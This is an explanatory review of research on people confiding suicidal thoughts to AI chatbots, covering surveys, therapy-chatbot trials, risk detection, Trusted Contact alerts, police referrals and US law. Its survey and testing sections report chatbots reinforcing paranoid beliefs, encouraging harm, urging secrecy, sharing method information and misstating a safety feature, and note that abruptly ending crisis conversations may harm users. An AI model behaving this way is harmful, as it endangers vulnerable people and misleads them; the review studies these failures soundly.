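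The score also combines signposting with escalation. People at higher risk may have disliked the idea of a human joining in, or they may have seen the helpline number too many times, and we can't tell which from the score. The reply about connecting to a human also didn't specify whether that meant, for example, a trained counsellor joining the chat or a police officer coming to the door, which are very different.

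Participants judged what would be appropriate for somebody else in a hypothetical situation, which may differ from what they would want in a crisis of their own. They were also not asked whether they would have stayed silent if they had expected a particular reply.

### Suggesting a professional or a friend

Most participants (89.1%) said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, and most of these people approved. But the suggestion had no detectable link with whether they then contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09) or someone they trusted (odds ratio 0.91).

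People who reported more frequent suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). These suggestions were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions to contact a professional were.

This fits the idea that burden is the main obstacle, since a chatbot's encouragement to call a sister might make the call seem like less of an imposition. Another possible explanation is that chatbots are more likely to suggest calling a sister to users who have already mentioned having a helpful one, and those users are more likely to call her anyway. Chatbots may also recommend professionals most insistently to people in the worst state, who may be the least willing to go. The researchers surveyed people only once, relied on their memory of a whole year of conversations,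 and didn't see any of those conversations.

### More harm among people with suicidal thoughts

Participants with recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits to those without, but they also reported relying more on AI, feeling more attached to it and more often having experiences they found harmful or destabilising. Only 3.0% of all participants had such experiences often or very often, while 74.8% found their conversations helpful that often.

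The researchers also asked about three kinds of bad behaviour by chatbots. Nearly half of the participants (46.0%) said a chatbot had reinforced an unfounded or paranoid belief, 28.2% said one had encouraged or normalised something harmful, and 14.4% said one had discouraged them from talking to others or suggested secrecy. At least one of these had happened to 44.1% of people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of people with them and 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year.

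These figures include anything that happened even "rarely", and participants decided for themselves what qualified. About one in seven of those who said a chatbot had encouraged harmful behaviour also said that a chatbot should do this, so some of them may have meant something fairly innocent. The amount people used AI had almost no connection with how much of this behaviour they reported, so heavier use doesn't explain why people in worse health reported more of it. They may have raised more dangerous subjects, or remembered bad replies more vividly.

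In the survey, 16.3% of respondents said AI was their only support. Of this group, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of other respondents, and most were not in care. The survey can't show whether they gave up other support because of AI or never had any. Losing the chatbot as a listener could matter most to this group, because the people around them may not know they are in danger.

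### What young people keep to themselves

Many young people also talk to chatbots about their mental health without telling anyone that they do. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult.

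People who hide their chatbot use may still be open about their distress. A boy might tell his mother that he is miserable without mentioning that he asked ChatGPT about it, just as he might not mention a web search. The survey questions were also about ordinary bad feelings, not specifically about suicidal thoughts.

Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots for advice (27.7%, compared with 19.2% overall). Like the survey of adults, this suggests that people often use AI alongside professional care, probably because those with the most serious problems look for help in many places.

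The pattern was similar in England, but far fewer young people reported using AI. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of 24,132 students had used it for mental health support in the past year. Of these, 92.1% had also used other support, and 63.2% wanted more. Some of the difference from the American figure probably comes from the questions. McBain and colleagues asked whether people had ever sought advice about feelings such as sadness or stress, and a teenager who once asked a chatbot about exam nerves could say yes without considering it mental health support.

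The number also depends on how researchers define harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are alarming, but they rely on what the teenagers remembered and how they interpreted it, with no transcripts to check.

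Even people with a therapist may not tell the therapist that they use a chatbot. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 study of first-year psychology students at a Belgian university, 42 of those who had used AI for their mental health were in treatment or had been in the past. Of these, 35 had not told their therapist about the conversations. But half of the 42 had already finished treatment, and some may have finished before they first used a chatbot.

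## Does telling a machine lead to help?

Confiding in a chatbot can make people feel better for a while, and a chatbot that passes their answers to a health service can bring more of them into care. It is much less clear whether chatbots help suicidal people, because trials of therapy chatbots tend to exclude such people. Among people who use chatbots for companionship, those who disclose most report lower well-being, though the chatbot may not be the cause.

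### Feeling better after a conversation

In an early experiment on whether disclosure brings relief, in 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner randomly assigned participants to talk about either their feelings on something that concerned them or their schedule for the day. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. The partner was always a person, because chatbots couldn't yet reply well to emotional disclosures.

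Ho reports in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that people who had talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who had talked about their schedule. The benefit was the same whether they believed they were talking to a person or a machine. So knowing that the listener is a machine doesn't seem to reduce the benefit, provided the replies are as good as a person's.

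However, the relief may not last equally well. In a dissertation, Ho (2018) reports that people's future well-being and the way they disclosed both depended on who they thought their partner was.

A later experiment, *Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), used real AI replies. In it, 279 people vented to what they believed was either a chatbot or a human. AI wrote the replies for both groups, and the researchers lightly edited the "human" ones to make them more believable. Both groups felt less stressed and less lonely afterwards, to a similar degree. But everyone vented, so some of the improvement might have happened without venting. The 2018 experiment addressed this problem by asking some people to talk about their schedule instead.

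People may get similar benefits from confiding in a chatbot or a human, but for different reasons. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment with 286 people, participants were less afraid of being judged by a chatbot but trusted a human more. They rated their disclosures to either listener as equally intimate, possibly because lower trust in the chatbot offset the reduced fear of judgment.

The listener's response seems to matter more than whether the listener is human. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, asked 801 people to share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner. How supportive the partner was affected how people felt afterwards, but whether they believed the partner was human did not. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* describes research in which practical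 suggestions, such as breathing techniques, helped people whether a human or an AI had written them. Adding or removing a sentence that acknowledged the person's feelings made no difference.

A bad response can be worse than none. According to *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, people did worse with a chatbot that talked about its own experiences but offered no support than with one that didn't respond.

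Feeling better is also a poor measure of safety. These experiments mostly concerned everyday worries or good news. A suicidal person could feel calmer after a conversation but still plan to die, and may need someone who can treat the depression or stay through the night.

### From a computer interview to a clinic

In the early 1970s, psychiatrists began using computers to find people at risk of suicide. John Greist and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wrote a program that interviewed suicidal patients and predicted whether each would attempt suicide. The first 22 patients to try it preferred it to talking to a physician.

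Time's *A computer may know* reports that the team compared the program's predictions with therapists' predictions in 72 cases. The program was better at identifying people who attempted suicide and slightly worse at identifying those who didn't. But its success seems to have rested on three patients, so it could easily have been luck.

In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts had a computer and then a psychiatrist interview 102 patients admitted to hospital after harming themselves. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did, but this may not have been because patients told it more. The researchers found that a patient's personality affected how the psychiatrist saw the symptoms, whereas a computer asks everyone the same questions in the same way.

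*Predictive Value of Baseline Electronic Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (eC-SSRS) Assessments* (Greist, Mundt and colleagues, 2014) analysed a computer version of a standard interview about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, covering 8,837 patients in 33 clinical studies. People who told the computer about past suicide attempts or an intention to act were more likely to report suicidal behaviour later.

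The interview still gave no warning about some people. Of the 2,077 patients in studies of physical illnesses and other non-psychiatric conditions, 11 reported suicidal behaviour during follow-up, but none reported suicidal thoughts with an intention to act. The predictions are also based entirely on what patients told the same computer, and several of the researchers had a financial interest in it.

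In these studies, what people told the computer could also reach a clinic. The 2014 software made answers available to staff almost immediately, and Greist and colleagues stress that only clinicians can provide the treatment and care that reduce suicides. People may disclose the same things to a general-purpose chatbot that has no connection to a clinic.

A much larger study in England looked at whether a chatbot brings more people into care. NHS Talking Therapies treats anxiety and depression, and 72% of the patients referred to it in 2021 had referred themselves. Some of its services put a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. It asks for contact details, gives standard symptom questionnaires, and attaches the answers to the person's record for a clinician to use.

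*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that didn't, over the three months before and after it arrived. About 129,400 people were referred to the services. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives the results from the version published in 2024.

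| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +15% | +6% |
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |

The overall gain may be slightly larger than the table shows. Referrals to the services with the chatbot rose from 30,690 to 36,070, an increase of nearly 18%. The figure for non-binary people, which was 235% in the 2023 version, is less certain because it probably reflects a small number of people.

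The study didn't randomly assign services to use the chatbot, so those that adopted it may have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Matching the services by their earlier referrals helps with this problem but can't rule it out. The researchers also worked for Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot.

The matched services had online forms, which also don't involve talking to a person, so the absence of a person may not explain the increase in referrals. Every visitor to the website could see the chatbot, while Habicht and colleagues describe the usual forms as daunting and hard to find. The chatbot also guided people through the questions. Any of these differences could have increased referrals without making anyone more willing to disclose.

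Comments from 42,332 users give some support to the idea that privacy mattered. People from gender minorities were more likely than men and women to mention the absence of a human, and some users said this spared them the anxiety of talking to a person. Asian and Black users more often mentioned realising that they needed treatment. But the comments averaged only 51 characters, and the software that sorted them was moderately accurate. They also came only from people who had finished the referral, so they can't show what put others off.

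Waiting times didn't change significantly compared with the matched services, and the chatbot didn't seem to reduce the number of assessments. That suggests the extra patients weren't just joining a longer queue, but it doesn't show that they got better. In Wigmore's *City academic authors Nature Medicine article*, Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, calls for more research on what the improved access leads to. Some users said they needed urgent support, which a referral for talking therapy may not provide.

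Still, these people gave a machine their symptoms and contact details to reach a clinician. They were asking for human involvement, unlike the soldiers and therapy patients who hid suicidal thoughts because they feared what a professional would do.

### Chatbots as treatment

A chatbot could also provide the treatment itself. Dartmouth researchers have been developing one called Therabot since 2019, and in March 2025 they published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them could use Therabot as much as they liked, while the other 104 were on a waiting list.

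Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that, among people with access to Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These figures include any improvement that would have happened without treatment. Comparing users with people on a waiting list helps to separate that improvement from Therabot's effect, but people on the list know they aren't getting treatment. The comparison also can't show whether Therabot did better than another app or an hour a week with a sympathetic stranger.

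In the Therabot trial, too, people watched over the chatbot. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the app also directed users to emergency or crisis services when it detected suicidal thoughts. The researchers warn that generative AI without clinicians can become dangerous for someone in crisis.

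If participants knew that staff were checking their messages, the checks didn't stop them from using the app or from telling it things that worried the staff. But there was no unmonitored version for comparison, so nobody knows what, if anything, they left out because of the checks.

Trials of other chatbots give a less certain picture. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, combined 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants in a 2026 meta-analysis, which didn't include Therabot. On average, people with a chatbot ended up with depression scores 0.46 standard deviations lower than those without one. That would be a worthwhile benefit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 lower to 0.10 higher, so there may be no benefit at all. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.01 beside this result, which doesn't fit the interval.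 Huang and colleagues describe the effect as not statistically significant.)

Results also varied between the trials. Huang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could lie between 1.50 standard deviations lower and 0.58 higher, a range from a very large benefit to a moderate harm. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Many participants were students, and most of the chatbots predate today's language models.

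Huang and colleagues also rated how strongly each chatbot encouraged self-disclosure. These ratings were only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether participants completed the programme. Emotionally responsive replies and tailored feedback were more clearly linked to completion. These comparisons between a few trials are rough, but they give no reason to think that getting people to say more is enough to keep them in treatment.

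For suicidal people, the bigger problem is that trials restrict who can take part. Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the Therabot trial's registry entry, shows that the trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality. A later Therabot trial listed by TrialX, for people with cannabis problems as well as depression or anxiety, excludes anyone at moderate or high risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The trial of chatbots alongside ordinary therapy described in Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study* excludes anyone who has ever been in hospital for suicidality.

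Researchers have good reasons to screen out people in immediate danger, since few would want to leave them on a waiting list or with an experimental chatbot. But a 51% fall in depressive symptoms among people who passed this screening doesn't show what happens when a person with a plan to die confides in ChatGPT. The first Therabot trial may be slightly more informative than the others, because it excluded people already being treated for suicidality and could have included some suicidal people who had told no one.

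### Do people who disclose more do worse?

Outside trials, people who confide in chatbots aren't always better off. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with characters such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it. They reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was larger among those more willing to disclose personal things to chatbots.

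The results from their statistical model give the size of the gap:

difference in well-being = −0.28 − 0.38 × *d*

At an average level of disclosure, people who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.28 points lower on well-being than other users. At one standard deviation above the average, they scored 0.66 points lower, and at one standard deviation below, they scored 0.10 points higher. Among the other users, disclosing more went with slightly higher well-being.

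This pattern depends on how the researchers identified companionship. When they used people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot instead of their stated main reason for using it, 51% of users counted as seeking companionship, and disclosure no longer made a significant difference to the gap. When they used actual chats, they couldn't estimate the effect of disclosure. The main result therefore depends on about 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason in a survey.

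Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their study also can't show that disclosing to a chatbot makes people unhappy. They point out that people who already feel worse may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to tell it more. In the conversations that users donated, those with high disclosure were often about emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%), while those with low disclosure covered topics such as philosophy and work stress.

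Loneliness could also produce the pattern. People with smaller social networks disclosed more to chatbots and were more likely to want companionship from them. The well-being score included questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone who turns to a chatbot because they have no friends will score lower on those questions from the first day, whatever the chatbot does. The researchers looked for signs that chatbot companionship made up for having few friends, and found none.

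To find out whether disclosure causes harm, researchers would have to vary how much people disclose, for example by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that encourages it, and follow all the participants for months. The survey gives a reason to run such an experiment, because studies that measure how people feel after one conversation would not detect a small loss of well-being each month.

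### Replacement or rehearsal?

The main worry is that telling a machine replaces telling a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on a chatbot for companionship may get into the habit of turning to it instead of other people. Relief could make this more likely. A woman who feels calmer after telling a chatbot about her panic has less reason to ring her sister, who goes on thinking everything is fine.

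Someone who tells a chatbot about their panic instead of calling their sister could lose more than one phone call. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a theory that people grow close when one reveals something and the other responds in a way that makes them feel understood and cared for. A sister who never hears about the panic can't respond to it. She also can't notice when it gets worse, and Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes her daughter's decline went unnoticed in this way.

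Talking to a chatbot may serve as rehearsal for talking to a person rather than as a replacement. Saying something once, where little seems to be at stake, may help people find the words and discover that the problem has a name and a treatment. Consistent with this, some users of the English referral chatbot said it had made them realise they needed help. In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, some people sought professional care or talked to a friend after using AI in a crisis, although some of them might have done so anyway. For someone who would otherwise have told nobody, the chatbot does not replace a human conversation.

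Rehearsal could help a teenager who is ashamed or doesn't know how to begin. It would probably do much less for someone who fears being sent to hospital, since practising the disclosure doesn't change what happens afterwards. The referral chatbot also had the advantage of passing the answers on, which ordinary chatbots don't do. A person who has told ChatGPT everything still has to start again with a doctor.

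Both accounts could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. The experiments on relief don't settle the question, because they measured how people felt and not whom they told next. The planned Therapy and Tech trial comes closer. Of its 204 participants, all already in therapy, half will also use a chatbot such as ChatGPT and half will carry on as usual. If the researchers also record what participants tell their therapists, they could see whether the chatbot makes people more or less open in therapy. But replacement would matter most to people who have told no one, and the trial includes only people who already have a therapist.

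## What happens today to a disclosure made to a chatbot?

An adult who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts will usually get a sympathetic reply and a helpline number, and probably nobody else will find out. OpenAI alerts a friend or relative only if the user arranged this in advance. It has said it does not report suicidal users to the police, though it does report some users who threaten others. But software scans the conversation, and the company holds a copy that a court can demand.

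Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about killing herself and hasn't told anyone. What happens next depends on which chatbot she is using, which settings she chose earlier and whether she also mentions hurting someone else. Her age would also matter if she were 16.

### The reply

The model answers before anyone else is involved. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give information about methods, calm the situation and encourage people to contact a professional or someone they trust, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs people to emergency services. Anthropic guides Claude partly through training that rewards suitable replies and partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation.

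*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compared company policies as of February 2026. When Google's system classified a message as very likely to be about suicide or self-harm, Gemini was supposed to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation. ChatGPT was more likely to keep talking, for example by suggesting a calming exercise.

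At this stage, no one else has learned anything, and the woman can see everything that has happened. But if she wanted someone to talk to, she loses the listener she chose when the chatbot stops talking. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may itself cause harm.

### Does the chatbot notice the danger?

Every later step depends on the system recognising what the user means. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers on how chatbots respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. In most of them, researchers sent messages to chatbots and graded the replies.

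The chatbots were generally good at sounding supportive. They did worst when the danger was moderate or the user only hinted at it, and they didn't ask about risk unprompted. They often took several turns to suggest a helpline or a professional. ChatGPT and Claude gave better answers than open-source models and many companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI. No chatbot suggested unprompted that the user put dangerous items out of reach, a standard part of safety planning.

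So a chatbot will probably understand the woman in the example, because she says plainly that she is thinking of killing herself. If she had written only that her family would be better off without her, it might not have understood that she was thinking of suicide. Kelly and colleagues' search ended in December 2025, and they note that new models appear too quickly for research to keep up, so today's chatbots may do better.

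In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested some newer models while checking whether software could grade chatbots as well as clinicians do. Their grading system is called VERA-MH. Language models played the users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, following ten profiles that differed in how suicidal the user was and how openly they talked about it. Three clinicians, who didn't know which chatbot they were grading, graded each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI.

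| Problem that clinicians marked as potentially harmful | Share of 270 ratings |
|---|---|
| Didn't notice signs of possible risk | 1.5% |
| Didn't ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3% |
| Gave no valid crisis resource available around the clock | 15.2% |
| Didn't encourage both professional help and contact with a trusted person | 10.4% |
| Shared information about possible suicide methods | 3.7% |

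The chatbots nearly always detected that something might be wrong, but about half the time they didn't ask directly whether the person was in danger. Asking matters most for people who only hint, because a direct question gives them a chance to say yes. If the chatbot doesn't ask, it may also decide what to do next without establishing whether there is any danger.

The low figure for missed signs seems to conflict with the review. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the simulated users may have been easier to understand than real people. Simulated users also face no consequences for telling the truth. Clinicians rated the simulated users' communication as only somewhat realistic, and judged that the users' openness matched the instructions in just 36.5% of ratings.

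The clinicians agreed with each other fairly well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.77 out of 1. When a language model graded the same conversations, its agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. But the most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one called the chatbot's behaviour best practice and the other called it potentially very harmful. The four models tested as graders also missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. The study supports using VERA-MH as a rough substitute for clinicians, but not as proof that a chatbot is safe. The researchers and the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, so an outside test would be useful.

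Companies' own tests also suggest that chatbots respond less reliably in conversations than to single messages. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The figure for the longer scenarios was 56% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic decided what counted as appropriate, and it ran the tests without the system prompt that users' conversations include. Both models are now older ones, but Saltz and Leibowicz mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have each acknowledged the general problem of safeguards weakening as a conversation goes on. People who confide in a chatbot for months are therefore relying on it when its safeguards are weakest.

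### The scan and the helpline number

While the woman types, other software may be checking her messages. OpenAI uses several kinds, including classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "possible threat". Anthropic runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on conversations in its Claude app. Users don't opt in to this scanning, and someone whose messages don't trigger anything sees no sign of it.

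If a disclosure triggers Claude's classifier, a banner appears with a link to helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude. The user can dismiss it, and it won't appear again for about two hours. Ignoring it doesn't affect the account. The banner can also offer a free, anonymous safety plan, made with the nonprofit Koko, where people can write down their warning signs, ways of coping and whom to contact. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the conversation.

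By design, the system also shows the banner to people who aren't in danger, such as someone asking how to help a friend or writing fiction about suicide. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. An unneeded banner irritates the user for a moment, but an unneeded message to her mother would do her much more harm.

Signposting lets users decide whether to call a helpline, but the person who answers may act on what they say. Helplines generally keep calls confidential, except when there is immediate, serious danger. Saltz and Leibowicz say that some helplines call the police in such cases, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalised against their will. For these people, calling may lead to what they were trying to avoid by talking to a machine.

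### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI added a way for ChatGPT to involve somebody the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe an optional feature that works as follows:

1. The user names one adult in the settings and gives an email address and, if possible, a phone number.
2. ChatGPT sends this person an invitation with the user's name and email address and an explanation of the role. The feature starts working only if they accept within a week.
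3. If software later detects that the user may be discussing suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests what to say.
4. Trained reviewers look at the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It explains that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It doesn't include any of the conversation.

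Both the reviewers and the contact may therefore learn of the disclosure. The reviewers are strangers who can read what the user wrote, while the contact, whom the user chose, learns only that the subject came up. The user knows that an alert is possible before anyone sends it. OpenAI adds that if ChatGPT doesn't show the warning, the conversation won't go to human review under this feature.

Human review should catch many of the software's false alarms, but it also means a stranger reads some conversations from users who turn out to be safe.

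The user has less control when it matters most. She agrees to the feature when she is feeling well, but ChatGPT may use it months later, when she wants to be left alone. OpenAI describes no way to cancel an alert once the warning has appeared. She can remove the contact in the settings at any time, but OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* explains that the contact is then told about the removal. The contact might well call to ask why.

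OpenAI may also have narrowed the feature since May. The announcement referred to conversations about self-harm, while the help page refers to suicide. People who hurt themselves without wanting to die may no longer trigger an alert, or OpenAI may only have changed the wording.

### Few people may know about it

The woman in the example has told nobody, so she may well not have named a contact, and ChatGPT would then have no one to alert. She might not have heard of the feature, called Trusted Contact. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee writes that neither she, her editor, nor several other users had heard about it from the app.

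A colleague then opened a new account, and the app didn't mention Trusted Contact during sign-up. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted. This was one test, and they were speaking to the chatbot instead of typing. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice. Even so, it is a bad sign when a product doesn't tell new users about a safety feature they have to set up in advance.

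OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who seems suicidal during a chat. That could be too late, because the contact still has to accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

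The people most likely to use the feature may already be open with others. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's conversations, runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts. In focus groups, members said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, thinks people who have never told anyone about such thoughts may be more reluctant to name one, and she doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome the feeling of being a burden. Someone who uses ChatGPT to avoid worrying her sister has a reason not to give OpenAI her sister's email address.

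### Parents and teenagers

A parent can link their OpenAI account to a 16-year-old's. OpenAI says that the parent can't read the teenager's conversations, but that it may alert them if its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert contains only what OpenAI thinks the parent needs to know to keep the teenager safe. A parent will usually want to know more, so the teenager may soon face questions.

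Teenagers with linked accounts have much less choice over who receives an alert than adults using Trusted Contact, who can choose a best friend and leave out their mother. A teenager can't choose anyone other than the linked parent, so the alert could go to the parent whose behaviour is causing the distress.

OpenAI has also said it might go further with minors. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user* quotes the company as saying it would try to reach the parents of a distressed user under 18 and, if it couldn't, would "contact the authorities in case of imminent harm".

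According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, OpenAI said its age-prediction system would treat users as teenagers by default when it couldn't tell their age, so an adult could come under the stricter rules by mistake.

Claude has no parental alerts, because Anthropic allows only adults to use the app. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags this for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. A 16-year-old who gives her age while asking for help could so lose access to the chatbot she was confiding in. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, although it found that Claude provides crisis resources when users mention suicide. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations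 with its characters.

### When the police find out

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. Its *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, said the company was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to law enforcement. The woman in the example should therefore not expect a visit from the police, although the word "currently" leaves OpenAI free to change its policy.

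If she had written about killing her husband, OpenAI might have called the police. Trained staff review flagged conversations and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour, and can ban the account. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. It doesn't mention warning the user before notifying the police, whereas Trusted Contact always begins with a warning.

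OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a public report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the people it reported were dangerous.

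A suicidal user can still be reported to law enforcement if he also threatens someone else. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and then himself, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

OpenAI has also made the opposite mistake of not reporting a dangerous user. In June 2025, its software flagged the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reviewers banned the account but didn't call the police. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that the reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning. A company blamed for a case like this has a strong reason to report more people, including some who would never have hurt anyone.

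Anthropic has reported users as well. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them and Anthropic told the police, who arrested her at home. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary". She may have been making excuses, but people who feel that nobody is listening would probably write to a chatbot this way.

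A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) accepts that Anthropic may have been right to act in both cases, but criticizes it for not publishing the threshold it uses.

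Anthropic's rules also seem to leave more room for reporting suicidal users than OpenAI's statement does. The privacy policy that Constantin quotes allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to "any person", which would include the user. That doesn't mean Anthropic makes such reports, and its published suicide protocol describes helplines and supportive replies, not calls to the police. But Anthropic has internal procedures for cases it hears about from outside, such as through another person's report, and the protocol doesn't describe what happens to the user then.

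### What the law requires

The main American laws on companion chatbots require operators to direct users to help, but not to escalate their disclosures. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish details of the protocol on their websites, as Anthropic has done.

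From July 2027, operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. These reports must not include personal information about users. The state will therefore learn how often chatbots show a helpline number, but not whether anyone called it. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

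New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators who break the law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law requires a company to tell a relative or the police about a suicidal user, so Trusted Contact goes beyond both laws. A company could comply by showing a crisis line number that the user has already seen many times.

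### Records and courts

Even if nobody reads the woman's message that night, someone might read it later. If she sues her employer or fights for custody of her children, the other side could ask a court for her conversations.

She would have much stronger protection if she had told a therapist. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts generally can't force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in confidence during treatment. The Court reasoned that people wouldn't speak freely without this protection. But the privilege belongs to treatment by licensed professionals, and a chatbot isn't a licensed professional. Saltz and Leibowicz add that chatbot services lack protections equivalent to American medical privacy law.

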